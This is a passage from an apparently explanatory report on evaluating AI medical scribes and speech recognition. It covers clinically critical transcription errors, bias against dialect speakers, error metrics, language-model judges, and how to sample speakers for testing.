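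In the Nigerian consultations, Gemini's corrections cut Canary's error rate for medical terms, such as drugs and diagnoses, from 30% to 26%, but Azure's only from 49% to 48%.

Most of the wrong medical terms, from 68% in the Nigerian set to 79% in the American one, differed from the right term by fewer than five characters. The language model fixed about two-thirds of these. For instance, it could turn "fexifenadine" into "fexofenadine", an antihistamine, because the first is not a word. It struggled when the error was plausible, as when the diabetes drug metformin came out as "warfarin", a blood thinner. In Canary's transcripts, correction removed 44 wrong medication names but also inserted 12 that were not in the reference transcripts.

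*Accents Still Confuse AI* reports a more complete correction. Whisper and WhisperX, a tool built on it, made significantly more errors with non-native speakers of English than with native speakers, and processing the transcripts with GPT-4o recovered the lost accuracy. According to the survey, a one-line prompt was enough. But the speech consisted of clinical texts, which are full of medical terms that help a model predict the next one. A patient rambling about a bad week provides much less of this context.

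A model that "corrects" a transcript of African American English might change "he be coughing" to "he is coughing", as some human transcribers do. Neither study tested for this.

Part of the problem is that the language model usually can't tell which words the ASR was unsure of. The survey describes a model trained to correct transcripts of speech by people with dysarthria. On recordings from a new source, it nearly doubled the WER by changing correct words. Adding the ASR's confidence in each word to the prompt prevented this. A buyer could ask whether a scribe's language model receives these confidence scores.

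The models in these experiments date from 2024, and newer ones are probably better at using context. They still can't recover a day of the week that the patient mentioned only once and the ASR transcribed incorrectly.

The errors that remain after correction may also be harder to notice. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* contrasts an error any dentist would notice, "the upper left K9 is measly angulated", with one that reads naturally, "upper left canine" in place of "upper right canine". The researchers worry that clinicians will trust a transcript more once a language model has made its grammar nearly perfect.

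### Seven accents and one scribe

Draper, Leake and colleagues (2026) ran one AI scribe in a mock GP surgery in Bristol in 2025 and found no significant difference between accents in the number of errors in its notes. Their paper, *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, is the closest thing to a direct test of whether accent affects note quality.

The team corrected transcripts of acted consultations by hand and used them as scripts, which speech synthesis software read in seven voices so that the wording stayed identical. The scripts covered diarrhoea, headache, a prostate complaint, a skin rash and sleep apnoea. The voices included American, Chinese, Indian, Irish and Scottish accents and a neutral reference voice. When one speaker had an accent, the other had the reference voice. People with Irish, Chinese and Nigerian accents also recorded the patient's part, which allowed the team to compare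 human and synthetic speech.

The scribe wrote notes on 70 of these consultations, and the team compared each note with the verified transcript to count omissions, factual inaccuracies and hallucinations (invented content). These errors did not differ significantly by patients' accent (p = 0.851) or doctors' accent (p = 0.98). If accent had no effect, chance alone would produce differences at least as large as those between patients' accents about 85% of the time.

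Most of the errors were omissions. The median numbers of inaccuracies and hallucinations were at or near zero for every accent. Omissions were most common for doctors with Chinese and Indian accents, with a median of three per note, and slightly more common for Scottish patients than for other patients. Error totals were similar for human and synthetic patients.

The transcripts contained errors linked to accent. The software confused short words such as prepositions, split words in the wrong place, replaced rare words and names, and sometimes dropped the final sound that marks a negative. Yet the notes were about equally good. Similarly, Sanni and colleagues found that summaries of African-accented consultations scored only about 2 points out of 100 lower when the language models worked from Whisper's transcripts.

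This is not evidence that the scribe is safe for speakers of minority dialects, mainly because none of them took part. The team chose synthetic voices that were easy to understand. Every voice also read the same script, taken from other people's consultations, so a Scottish patient could not say "I dinnae ken" and nobody could leave out "is" or "are". Mojarad and Tang found that leaving out those verbs raised error rates much more than a common feature of pronunciation did, an effect that a fixed script cannot detect.

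The test was also small. Five scenarios allow only about five consultations for each synthetic voice in each role, which is far too few to conclude from a non-significant result that the voices did not differ. In another part of the same study, actors played four scenarios with five patient personalities. The median number of errors was 1.5 for conscientious patients and 3.5 for extraverted ones, but even this difference was not statistically significant.

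Counting all errors together makes an accent effect even harder to find, because AI scribes leave things out for every patient, for reasons unrelated to speech. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven products and found that omissions were the most common error. If a typical note has two or three omissions anyway, one extra mishearing in every fourth consultation would not stand out in the total, even if it concerned a drug dose.

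The Bristol team also played the same scribe public recordings of people with five kinds of speech impairment and measured how many words it recognised. It recognised nearly all the words from speakers with cleft palate and vowel disorders, but far fewer from speakers with phonological impairment, who regularly drop or swap certain sounds. The recordings were not consultations, so the scribe wrote no notes from them, and the test doesn't show how many of these errors its language model would have corrected. The team recommends reporting results separately by accent and impairment, and wants tests on real consultations with several speakers.

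### Small errors that change the note

In the Bristol test, the voices were clear and the audio was clean. In the noise experiment by Jiang and colleagues, mild, steady noise barely changed the WER but doubled the share of unsafe notes. The team compared each consultation only with itself and kept the language model, its instructions and its settings the same, so any change in the note had to come from the change in the transcript. GPT-5.2 graded each note from 1 to 5 against a list of facts that physicians had checked, and a grade of 1 or 2 counted as unsafe.

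The transcription errors behind the bad notes were often tiny. A patient who could climb "3 or 4 flights of stairs" before feeling breathless was recorded as managing "three or four steps", which describes a much sicker person. Pain that had lasted two hours was transcribed as lasting two days. In another transcript, a patient who had said "I don't see that larger circular rash" was recorded as seeing it. All three incorrect sentences are grammatical and medically plausible, so nothing in them signals an error to a language model.

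In recordings without added noise, the transcript got at least one clinically relevant negation wrong in 19% of consultations. With background voices at the lowest volume tested, this rose to 35%.

The scribe's language model also assigned each patient a level of urgency. Under the mild noise, this level matched the one for the clean recording 93% of the time. But in 44% of consultations, the noisy version had at least one false safety-critical warning that the clean version lacked, so a clinic that checked only the urgency levels would have missed most of the errors caused by the noise.

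Jiang and colleagues also tried making the model quote the transcript for every safety-related statement and delete any statement without a matching quotation. This cut unsafe notes from 40% to 33% in the loudest steady noise, and from 92% to 71% with the loudest background voices. The check removes what the language model made up, but it misses transcription errors, because a quotation of an error such as "I see that larger circular rash" still matches the transcript.

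This experiment varied the noise but not the speech, so it can't show how a dialect affects a note. An AI model also graded the notes. The team did not grade any notes written from the human transcripts, so it is unclear how many of the unsafe notes in the clean condition came from transcription errors and how many from mistakes the language model made in writing the notes. The experiment does show that a difference of less than one point in WER can accompany a large difference in the notes.

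Errors have also been reported in real care. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a case that Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, raised in August 2026. A patient was told that they had demyelination, the nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis, because an AI scribe had dropped the "null" from the result "null demyelination", which meant there was none. Either the ASR or the language model could have lost the word.

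### When the interpreter makes the mistake

Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, planted errors in consultations to see how many would reach the note. Three medical students, all native Spanish speakers, acted out five scripted consultations as patient, clinician and interpreter. The interpreter deliberately made 20 errors, each an omission, a change or an addition. The team played the recordings to two AI scribes, which repeated 11 and 12 of the errors in their notes.

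Like speech recognition errors, interpreting errors give the scribe a wrong English version of what the patient meant. These scribes had an advantage, because the recording also included the patient's correct words in Spanish. In one consultation, a carer said that a child wheezed when he breathed, but the interpreter left this out. Only one of the two scribes recovered the wheeze from the Spanish.

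Errors in translating the patient's words reached the note far more often than errors in translating the clinician's. One scribe repeated 8 of the 10 errors made in translating the patient and 3 of the 10 made in translating the clinician. The other repeated all 10 of the patient's and 2 of the clinician's. The scribes may handle English better than Spanish, or may give more weight to what clinicians say. Rabotin and colleagues examined the notes but not the transcripts, so they could not tell whether a scribe had transcribed the Spanish wrongly or had transcribed it correctly but not used it.

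In one case a patient said that she did not hear well and had ringing in one ear. The interpreter mentioned only the ringing, and one scribe wrote that there were "no other hearing problems". The omission became a denial, which the next doctor would have little reason to question. Rabotin and colleagues counted such cases as errors that had survived. If these cases are instead counted as errors the scribes introduced, the totals fall to 9 and 11 out of 20, so only one scribe is still "over half".

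A note can also record the clinician's words correctly but leave out an interpreter's error. A clinician advised two Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter told the patient every four. Both notes recorded six, so the patient could take too much while the record showed the right advice.

The percentages are rough because they come from 20 scripted errors and two products, tested in August 2025. Transcription errors in what the patient says may be more likely to reach the note than errors in what the clinician says. For a dialect test, this result is more useful than the percentages because the patient is usually the one speaking the dialect.

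### Errors that do not come from the transcript

Some notes would be wrong even if the software transcribed every word correctly, and a test has to allow for that. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 565 notes that three commercial AI scribes wrote from 142 consultations, mostly in August 2026. The consultations were recordings of UK GPs with actors as patients, visits to US clinics, and 40 scenarios that the team wrote. AI models flagged 5,898 possible errors in the notes. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, a third broke ties, and 618 remained.

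At least one of these verified errors appeared in 31.3% of the notes. Many of the errors were names, sexes or dates that the scribe had invented. None of the scribes had access to a patient record, and a scribe connected to a clinic's records might not make those mistakes. Excluding those errors, the rate was 24.8%. Two clinicians checked separate random samples of the verified errors. One upheld 20 of 21 and the other 12 of 12.

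One of the three products received the written transcript instead of the audio, so it did no speech recognition. Still, 21% of its notes contained a verified error, and many of them left out a diagnosis that the doctor had told the patient. The two products that received the audio had errors in 40% and 42% of their notes. Speech recognition may not explain all of the difference, because the products differ in other ways, and Fox and colleagues warn against ranking them.

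Some of the listening products' errors look like mishearings. Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, became cetirizine, an antihistamine. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed that might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. The note should have left the allergy blank or marked it as unclear. If scribes tend to fill gaps with something specific, the patients whose words the software misses most often are likely to have the most invented facts in their records. The audit compared products rather than accents, so it did not test this.

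The figure of one note in three also depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. Fox and colleagues rechecked 115 of the notes with the same AI model but told it to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The share of notes with an error rose from 28% to 97%. By contrast, Medical Economics (2026) reports a pilot in which physicians judged 94.7% of 356 notes free of significant errors. A clinic comparing dialect speakers with mainstream speakers should therefore apply the same standard to both groups and be wary of comparing its own rate with a published one.

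### Testing the transcript and the note

The next doctor reads the note, so testers should judge a scribe mainly by its notes. A transcript with a high error rate can be harmless. In an example from *WER is Unaware* (2025), a doctor asks about nausea and vomiting and the patient answers, "Uh, no, no, been feeling fine actually." The software wrote "no no it's sitting fine actually". That is three errors in seven words, a WER of 43%, but a clinician would understand the same thing from both. In the noise experiment, by contrast, the transcripts hardly changed but the notes became much less safe.

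But a clinic that tested only the notes would not know what to fix. If notes for Aboriginal patients have more errors, the ASR may be mishearing them, or the language model may be mishandling a correct transcript, for example by turning a polite "yeah" into a firm yes. A better microphone or a different ASR system might solve the first problem but would not solve the second.

It also takes fewer recordings to detect a gap between groups from transcripts than from notes. Adedeji and colleagues' Nigerian consultations averaged 1,437 words, each of which the software could get right or wrong, while a note may contain only two or three errors. A clinic with 20 recordings per group might see a clear difference in WER but nothing conclusive in the notes. The transcript results would also indicate what could happen if the vendor replaced the language model with one that repaired fewer errors.

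A tester can separate speech recognition errors from language model errors by having the scribe write two notes for each consultation, one from the audio and one from the reference transcript. Suppose 20% of the notes written from reference transcripts contain a serious error, for dialect and mainstream speakers alike. When the notes are written from audio, the figure rises to 38% for dialect speakers and 24% for mainstream speakers. Speech recognition has then added 18 percentage points for dialect speakers and 4 for mainstream speakers. If the dialect speakers' notes were also worse when written from reference transcripts, the language model would be contributing to the gap too.

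For products that don't accept a written transcript, the tester could ask people whom the software recognises well to read the reference transcript aloud, as the Bristol team did with synthetic voices. This comparison is rougher because the readers may stumble over grammar that isn't theirs.

Whoever checks the notes has to compare them with the recording or the reference transcript, not with the scribe's own transcript. In that transcript the man with stomach pain said "Thursday", so a note with "Thursday" in it would pass the check.

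## Which errors matter clinically, and how can they be counted?

In an invented example, a patient says, "I don't take the blood thinner no more", which is eight words. One ASR system writes "I take the blood thinner some more". It drops "don't" and replaces "no" with "some", so its WER is 2/8, or 25%. Another writes "I don't take a blood thinner anymore". It replaces "the" with "a" and turns "no more" into "anymore", which counts as a substitution and a deletion, so its WER is 3/8, or 37.5%.

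The system with the better score reversed the meaning. A doctor relying on its transcript would think the patient was still protected against clots and would have no reason to ask why the patient had stopped. This is a critical error, meaning one that could change a diagnosis, a treatment or a safety decision. The other transcript has more errors, but none of them are critical.

### Clinicians' labels and standard scores

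*WER is Unaware*, from November 2025, tested whether standard scores pick out the errors that worry clinicians. Most of the team worked for Ufonia, a company whose AI agent, Dora, phones patients. The team used only the patients' side of 42 conversations. Of these, 21 were real calls in which Dora checked on people after cataract surgery, transcribed by Google's Chirp, and 21 were mock GP consultations from the public PriMock57 collection, transcribed by Deepgram's Nova-3.

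The researchers matched each thing a patient said with the software's transcript and discarded the perfect transcripts. From the rest they chose 298 pairs, deliberately including some very bad ones from the mock consultations. The average word error rate was 51%, so the sample can't show how often harmful errors occur, but it can show whether a score separates harmful errors from harmless ones.

Two eye doctors read each pair, along with the few lines of conversation before it, and judged whether the transcript alone, if nobody corrected it, would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. They rated each pair as no change (0), a change with minimal clinical impact (1) or a change with significant clinical impact (2). They gave the same rating for 79% of pairs, and most of their disagreements were about whether an error was a 0 or a 1. They then met and settled the differences.

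The team compared these labels with 28 automatic measures, using a rank correlation that is 0 when a score has no relation to the labels and 1 when it ranks transcripts in the same order as the labels. WER reached 0.21 and the character error rate 0.23. The best result, 0.42, came from a small language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A score with a correlation of 0.21 is somewhat useful, but it would often rate a dangerous transcript as better than a harmless one.

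For example, a doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing whether their lips were swelling or their throat was closing up, which can be signs of a life-threatening allergic reaction. The patient began, "Not throat, but I can", and then described something in the lips. The software wrote "not so but i can". The clinicians rated this error as significant, though its WER was only 12%. This transcription scored better on all 28 measures than "it's sitting fine actually", the harmless error described earlier. The team chose these two examples to make its point, so the correlations are fairer evidence.

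### A language model as judge

Having clinicians read every transcript is too expensive, so the team also tried a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge. It received the human and software versions of the conversation and chose 0, 1 or 2. A program improved the model's instructions by trying them on 218 of the labelled pairs and rewriting them after mistakes. The team used another 30 pairs to choose which rewrite to keep, and the last 50 for testing.

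The judge matched the clinicians' final label on 45 of the 50 pairs, or 90%. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that raw agreement overstates a judge's performance when one answer dominates, as it does here. The scores reported for each label imply that 31 of the 50 pairs were harmless, so a judge that always answered 0 (harmless) would have scored 62%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

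The same arithmetic gives 13 pairs with a significant error. The judge labelled 11 of them correctly and called at most one of the others harmless. One clinician's original labels were also right on 11, and the other's on 8. The judge's result is impressive, but with only 13 cases, its true rate of catching significant errors could be between about 55% and 98%.

The result also depends on the model. With the same instructions, GPT-5 had a kappa of 0.46 and a small Llama model had 0.14. The comparison is a little unfair to them, since the team had tuned the instructions on Gemini, but a clinic still can't swap in another model and assume the 90% holds. Newer models have replaced all of these and need their own check.

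The judge's instructions matter as much as its accuracy. They class "two days" becoming "two weeks" and "once a day" becoming "twice a day" as minor errors. By that rule, moving the stomach pain from Tuesday to Thursday would be minor, and so would an error that doubled how often a patient takes a drug. But Jiang and colleagues told their AI grader to treat a wrong number, unit or time as a high-risk error if it could plausibly increase the danger to the patient. The two judges could therefore rate the same transcript differently even if both followed their instructions.

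### Error rates on medical terms

A simpler method is to count errors only in medical terms. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) does this with a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. The program first puts both transcripts into a standard form, so that "five hundred" and "500" match. It then deletes every word that is not on the list and calculates WER on what is left. A name of several words counts as one unit, so "insulin lispro" in place of "insulin glargine" is scored as completely wrong, even though "insulin" matches.

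Medical terms are scored separately because they are rare in conversation. They made up 2.7% of the words in the PriMock57 consultations, where Behling scored only the doctors' side. Software that got only the medical terms wrong would therefore have a WER of about 3%. A system with a high overall WER can also do about as well as others on medical terms. MedASR, which was built for doctors' dictation, had a WER of 43% on those consultations, about twice that of the general-purpose systems, but its error rate on medical terms was 24.5%, in the same range as theirs.

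This measure doesn't help with the blood thinner sentence. If "blood thinner" is on the list, both transcripts contain it and both score 0%. If it isn't, there is nothing to score. The crucial word was "don't", which is not a medical term.

The result also depends heavily on the list. Behling's contained only 20% of the words that people had marked as medical in a collection of Indian clinical recordings. Much of this gap was deliberate, since the list covers Canadian drug names and leaves out laboratory tests. Other teams let a language model pick out the medical terms instead. When Behling tried this on the Indian recordings, one system's error rate rose from 31% to 39%, although the ranking of the systems hardly changed. Two vendors' "medical" error rates are therefore not comparable unless they used the same list.

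The larger problem for dialect speakers is that Behling's list comes from drug registers and diagnostic codes, which use the vocabulary of professionals. Some older Black Americans in the South call diabetes "sugar". If such a patient says "my sugar been bad" and the software writes "my shoulder been bad", an error count based on the list will probably miss the mistake. A clinic in Newcastle would have the same trouble with "bairn" (child).

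The remedy is to build part of the list from local speech. *Text-Only Domain Adaptation for Low-Resource Medical ASR* (2026), a study of Hausa, a West African language, used a list of 66 terms fixed before the test. Of these, 48 appeared much more often in the project's medical material than in general Hausa, experts approved 58, and 40 met both conditions. A clinic could do something similar with transcripts of its own patients, then ask speakers of the dialect what is missing.

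### Drugs and doses that go missing

Recall is the share of the important items in the reference transcript that the software gets right. Appen's *MedTerm-90* (2026) measured it for seven commercial systems on 1,413 real dictations by physicians, in which clinicians had validated 30,017 items such as drugs, diagnoses and laboratory values. The best system, ElevenLabs Scribe v2, had a recall of 83%, and the worst, Grok, 67%. Amazon's medical service came sixth overall but first on medication names, so the system with the highest overall recall may not be the right one for a clinic that cares most about drugs. Appen sells speech data to AI developers and has an interest in showing that they need more of it.

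Calculating recall requires deciding which transcriptions count as correct. Appen treated "126/62" and "one twenty-six over sixty-two" as the same blood pressure. Near-misses are harder to judge. Reviewers went through 12,326 of them and accepted about a fifth. For example, they accepted "para vertebral" for "paravertebral" but rejected "Unglyza" for "Onglyza", a diabetes drug.

Some tests use spelling similarity to decide which errors count, which is dangerous. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026), a study of meetings about breast cancer patients, counted a phrase as recognised if the software's version was at least 80% similar in spelling. "Grade 1" and "grade 3" differ in one of seven characters, so they are 86% similar. The rule would accept either for the other, although grade 3 cancers are the most aggressive and grade 1 the least.

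Recall has two other gaps. It ignores anything the software adds, so an invented drug doesn't lower the score. Testers can fix this by also reporting precision, the share of items in the transcript that somebody said. The second gap is harder to close, because recall checks only that the drug is present. The transcript "I take the blood thinner some more" would have perfect recall and precision even if the patient said they had stopped taking it.

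Appen acknowledges that physicians dictating alone into a telephone or recorder are also easier to transcribe than patients in conversation, so the figures probably overstate how well a scribe would perform.

### Negation, sides and numbers

Errors in a few small words do disproportionate damage, so a tester can check those words directly. The tester marks every symptom, drug and condition in the reference transcript as present or absent, and notes its side of the body, number, unit and time. A reviewer or a program then looks for each one in the software's transcript and records whether its status has changed. This check catches the reversal in the blood thinner sentence and does not flag the harmless version.

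The unit of counting affects the result. Jiang and colleagues counted the consultations with at least one flipped negation. By that measure, a consultation with five flips counts the same as a consultation with one, and a long consultation is more likely to fail than a short one. If the dialect speakers in a test have longer consultations, their results will look worse for that reason alone. Dividing the number of flips by the number of marked items avoids this.

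*Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* is a useful guide to what to put on the checklist. In radiology reports, common errors included "left" for "right" and "one" for "none". Software also often misses sounds that mean yes or no, such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh". Many transcribers leave these sounds out as noise, but "uh-uh" may be a patient's whole answer to a question about chest pain. If the reference transcript omits it, no measure will show that the software missed it.

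Negation needs particular care in dialects that use more than one negative to mean no, such as African American English and Aboriginal English. If "I don't take the blood thinner no more" is transcribed as "I don't take a blood thinner anymore", the change is harmless, but a program that counts negative words will flag it. A program that treats two negatives as cancelling out will do worse, since it will interpret the patient's sentence to mean that they still take the drug. The person or program marking the reference therefore has to treat such sentences as negative.

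### Similarity of meaning

Other measures compare the meaning of two transcripts instead of their words. A language model converts each sentence, or each word in its context, into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Text that the model has learned to treat as similar gets similar numbers, and the score measures how close the two lists are. Harmless changes such as "anymore" for "no more" have little effect on this score, although WER counts them as errors.

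Meaning-based measures often give opposites similar numbers, because people say "pain" and "no pain" in the same situations and with the same surrounding words. In the throat example, BERTScore, a widely used measure, scored the dangerous transcript higher (0.97 out of 1) than the harmless one (0.89). Meaning-based measures did better than WER overall in *WER is Unaware*, but none did well.

The scores are also hard to interpret. A WER of 10% is easy to picture, but it is unclear what a similarity of 0.93 means for a patient. *A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics and Identifying Critical Errors* (Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and proposes a way to convert such scores into an equivalent error rate.

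These measures may reveal gaps between groups that WER hides. Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, scored about 185,000 recordings with six measures. The ASR system, the dataset, the recording and the speaker's age, sex, native language and any speech impairment together explained 29% of the variation in a version of WER that takes meaning into account, and 4% of the variation in ordinary WER. They conclude that researchers who rely on WER alone will overlook burdens on particular speakers. Of the 305 recent speech recognition papers they surveyed, 180 reported only WER.

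That conclusion may be right, but a score that depends more on who is speaking could reflect either real losses of meaning or an underlying language model that handles those speakers' wording less well. The study can't distinguish the two because it didn't ask people how much meaning each transcript had lost. *Everyone deserves their voice to be heard* (2024), a study of gender bias in Dutch speech recognition, calculated a meaning-based score but judged fairness by differences in WER instead.

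### Weighting errors by harm

None of the measures so far accounts for how serious an error is. In the seven-scribe study, Draper, Cox and Lamb-Riddell compared the notes from eight recorded consultations with a checked transcript, had doctors rate the severity of every error, and combined the ratings into an Impact Score. Omissions made up 84% of the errors, with a median of one to six per consultation depending on the product. Inventions and factual inaccuracies were much rarer but more often serious, so a product with few errors could still be one of the more dangerous.

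Draper and colleagues calculated a linear and an exponential version of the score, and the choice between them can change which product scores better. Suppose doctors rate errors from 1 (trivial) to 4 (could cause severe harm). Scribe A leaves out six trivial details, and scribe B invents one allergy, an error rated 4.

| Way of scoring (invented weights) | Scribe A: six trivial errors | Scribe B: one severe error | Which looks worse |
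|---|---|---|---|
| Simple count | 6 | 1 | A |
| Linear weights (1, 2, 3, 4) | 6 | 4 | A |
| Exponential weights (1, 2, 4, 8) | 6 | 8 | B |

No calculation can show which weights are correct, because they express how many small errors someone would accept to avoid a large one. A tester should therefore choose the weights before seeing any results. Otherwise, the tester could easily settle on weights that favour the product the clinic already likes.

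*SITAR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the problem by basing its score mainly on the worst error. It puts each error on one of three main levels: the listener would understand the situation the same way, the listener would understand it differently but the outcome would stay the same, or the outcome would change. The number of errors can raise the score by less than a third of a level, so twenty harmless changes can't outweigh one "fifty" in place of "fifteen". SITAR is a small model trained partly on language models' judgments. It gives the same answer every time, which large language models often don't, but it was made for speech in general and has no medical training.

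The number of critical errors, reported separately from all other errors, is still the easiest figure to explain, and a hospital would learn more from a list of those errors than from any weighted average. Appen's reviewers classified 6,425 near-miss transcriptions on a five-level scale and rated 191 as potentially fatal and 1,027 as serious. All seven systems wrote "hypernatremia" (too much sodium in the blood) for "hyponatremia" (too little), although the two conditions need opposite treatment. Two systems changed Toradol, an anti-inflammatory, to tramadol, an opioid.

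### Review by clinicians

All of these measures depend on clinicians' judgment at some point, and clinicians disagree. The two clinicians in *WER is Unaware* agreed 79% of the time, with a kappa of 0.54, which is only moderate agreement. Both were ophthalmologists, although more than half of the pairs they judged came from general practice. A reasonable minimum is to have two reviewers judge each error separately and then settle their differences. They shouldn't know which product or which group of speakers a note came from.

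HospiMedica's *Speech recognition alone cannot sustain transcription process* describes a 2018 study of 217 dictated notes. The software got 7.4% of words wrong, and reviewers judged 5.7% of those errors clinically significant, or about 40 significant errors per 10,000 words. After a transcriptionist and then the doctor had corrected the notes, 0.3% of words were wrong and 6.4% of those errors were significant, or about 2 per 10,000 words. The software is long out of date, but the same calculation still gives a clinical safety officer a more concrete number to weigh than an overall error rate. It does not determine how many such errors a buyer should accept.

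Omissions are the hardest errors for reviewers to catch, and an article from the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons calls them perhaps the most dangerous risk of scribes. Reviewers therefore need a list of what the note should contain. Jiang and colleagues had a language model break each human transcript into separate facts, such as a symptom, its timing or a drug the patient was taking, and physicians then removed invented facts and added missing ones. With such a list, a reviewer can mark each fact as present, wrong or missing.

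Reviewing transcription errors takes both a speaker of the dialect, who can say what changed, and a clinician, who can say whether the change matters. A doctor who doesn't know African American English may well label "he is coughing" a harmless version of "he be coughing". But "he be coughing" means that he coughs regularly, and losing that information could matter a good deal if the patient is a child with possible asthma.

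### Measures that may be unfair

A measure that is less accurate for one group of speakers can hide a real gap in safety or show one that doesn't exist. Suppose a scribe makes 20 critical errors with dialect speakers and 10 with the same number of mainstream speakers. If a language-model judge detects 9 of the 20 and 9 of the 10, the scribe will appear equally safe for both groups.

A language model used to count errors may itself be biased against dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) finds that language models tend to favour standard wording over valid African American English, even when the user writes in the dialect. A judge with that tendency might treat "he is coughing" as a correction of the patient's wording, not a transcription error. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models on statements about housing and found that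 they linked statements in African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than equivalent statements in standard American English. Counting errors is a narrower task than describing people, but a judge that also rates how reliable or clear a patient sounds could be affected by this bias.

The closest evidence on scoring comes from *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025), which tested 17 reward models, the models AI developers use to score answers as a person would. The study used a program to rewrite a standard set of questions and answers in African American English, then checked whether each model still preferred the answers that people had chosen. Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. When one question changed from "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" to "What my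 partner iPhone PIN?", a model switched from preferring the answer that refused to preferring the one that revealed a PIN.

The evidence is weaker on text that people wrote. All 17 models scored the standard version higher when a program had produced the dialect version. On pairs of texts written by people, six models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored African American English significantly higher, and two showed no clear preference. The program's sentences can sound unnatural, which may account for some of the penalty. A judge could therefore be biased for or against the dialect, so a clinic can't correct for the bias by adding a fixed amount to dialect speakers' results.

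Dialects with less written material may be even harder for models to judge. *Assessing Thai Dialect Performance in LLMs with Automatic Benchmarks and Human Evaluation* (2025) tried using Gemini 2 and GPT-4o to rate the fluency of text in Thai dialects. On Lanna, a northern variety, Gemini's ratings correlated with native speakers' ratings at only 0.54, and the researchers returned to human judges. Those models are now old, and fluency isn't the same as clinical meaning. But Gemini had scored well on the study's dialect tasks, so a model that can use a dialect can't be assumed to judge it well.

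None of these studies tested a judge of clinical transcripts on dialect speech, and *WER is Unaware* doesn't report its results by accent or dialect. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024), which concerns judges of offensive language, argues that testers should check whether a judge is consistent across dialects as well as whether it agrees with people.

Matched pairs can test whether the judge treats the same error differently depending on dialect. In one pair, the speaker says either "I don't take the blood thinner no more" or "I don't take the blood thinner any more", and both are transcribed as "I take the blood thinner some more". The two errors are equally serious, so the judge should give them the same label. Other pairs should test harmless changes in the same way. A few dozen pairs, written by people who speak the dialect, would reveal a crude bias in an afternoon.

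Clinicians and dialect speakers should then label a sample of real errors from each group, to check the software judge's labels against theirs. The check should measure the share of critical errors the judge missed in each group, not its overall accuracy. If the shares differ clearly, people need to review the errors of both dialect and mainstream speakers, because using people for one group and software for the other would create a new difference between them.

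The older measures are also biased. WER penalises dialect speakers for spelling variants, and a word list compiled from textbooks leaves out the words they use for their symptoms. Since an average can hide how one group fares, Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, recommend also reporting the median and spread for each group. The median is a poor choice for critical errors because it will be zero even if three notes in ten contain one. The share of notes with at least one critical error, reported for each group, is more informative.

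In the table, a dialect speaker is someone who speaks the same variety as the patient.

| Measure | What it catches | What it misses | Who must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate (WER) | Any changed, missing or added word | How much each error matters | Dialect speaker, to check the reference transcript |
| Error rate on medical terms | Wrong drugs, diagnoses and symptoms | "Don't", "left", and patients' own words if the list lacks them | Clinician and dialect speaker, to build the list |
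| Recall of drugs and doses | Items lost or garbled | Invented items, unless precision is reported too; whether the patient takes the drug | Clinician, to rule on near-misses |
| Checks on negation, side and number | Reversed answers, wrong side, wrong dose or date | Everything not on the checklist | Dialect speaker, to mark what the patient meant |
| Similarity of meaning | Large changes of meaning; forgives rewording | Single-word reversals; may misread dialect | Clinician and dialect speaker, to check a sample |
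| Language-model judge | Most serious errors, in one small test | Some critical errors, possibly more in dialect speech | Clinician and dialect speaker, to label a sample from each group |
| Severity-weighted score | Rare but dangerous errors | Depends on the weights; can bury one severe error under trivial ones | Clinician, to rate harm; weights fixed in advance |
| Clinician review | Errors that would change care | Omissions, without a list of facts; changes in dialect meaning | Two clinicians, with a dialect speaker |

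## Whose voices should be in the test, and how many?

A clinic can count critical errors correctly and still learn very little if it records the wrong people or too few of them. If it scores 1,000 utterances from 20 volunteers in their thirties reading aloud in a quiet office, the result shows only how well the scribe transcribes those 20 people when they speak carefully.

### Starting from the appointment book

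The people in the test should resemble the people who use the service, so the best starting point is its appointments over the past year. A patient register would give the same weight to someone who comes every fortnight and someone who comes once in five years.

A test sample that matches a clinic's mix of speakers would have too few dialect speakers. If 12% of the clinic's consultations are with speakers of Aboriginal English, 100 patients picked at random will include about 12 of them. The clinic should recruit equal numbers of dialect and mainstream speakers, and weight the results by the true proportions only when it calculates an overall error rate. If the word error rate is 30% for dialect speakers and 8% for everyone else, the overall rate is 10.6% (0.12 × 30 + 0.88 × 8), not the 19% that a simple average of the two groups gives.

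Race and birthplace are poor guides to how a person speaks. Koenecke and colleagues would have found almost no gap in error rates between Black and white speakers if their only Black speakers had come from Rochester, and a very large gap if they had all come from Princeville. Testers should ask people which varieties they speak, with whom, and where they grew up, then check the answers against a few minutes of each person's recording.

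Hung, Cardoso and colleagues show one way to do that check in *Biases and Speech-to-Text Efficacy for British English Varieties*. Two phoneticians listened for 61 accent features in two answers from each speaker, then divided the number they heard by the number of places where one could have occurred. This is fairer than dividing by the number of words, because some sentences offer more chances to sound local than others.

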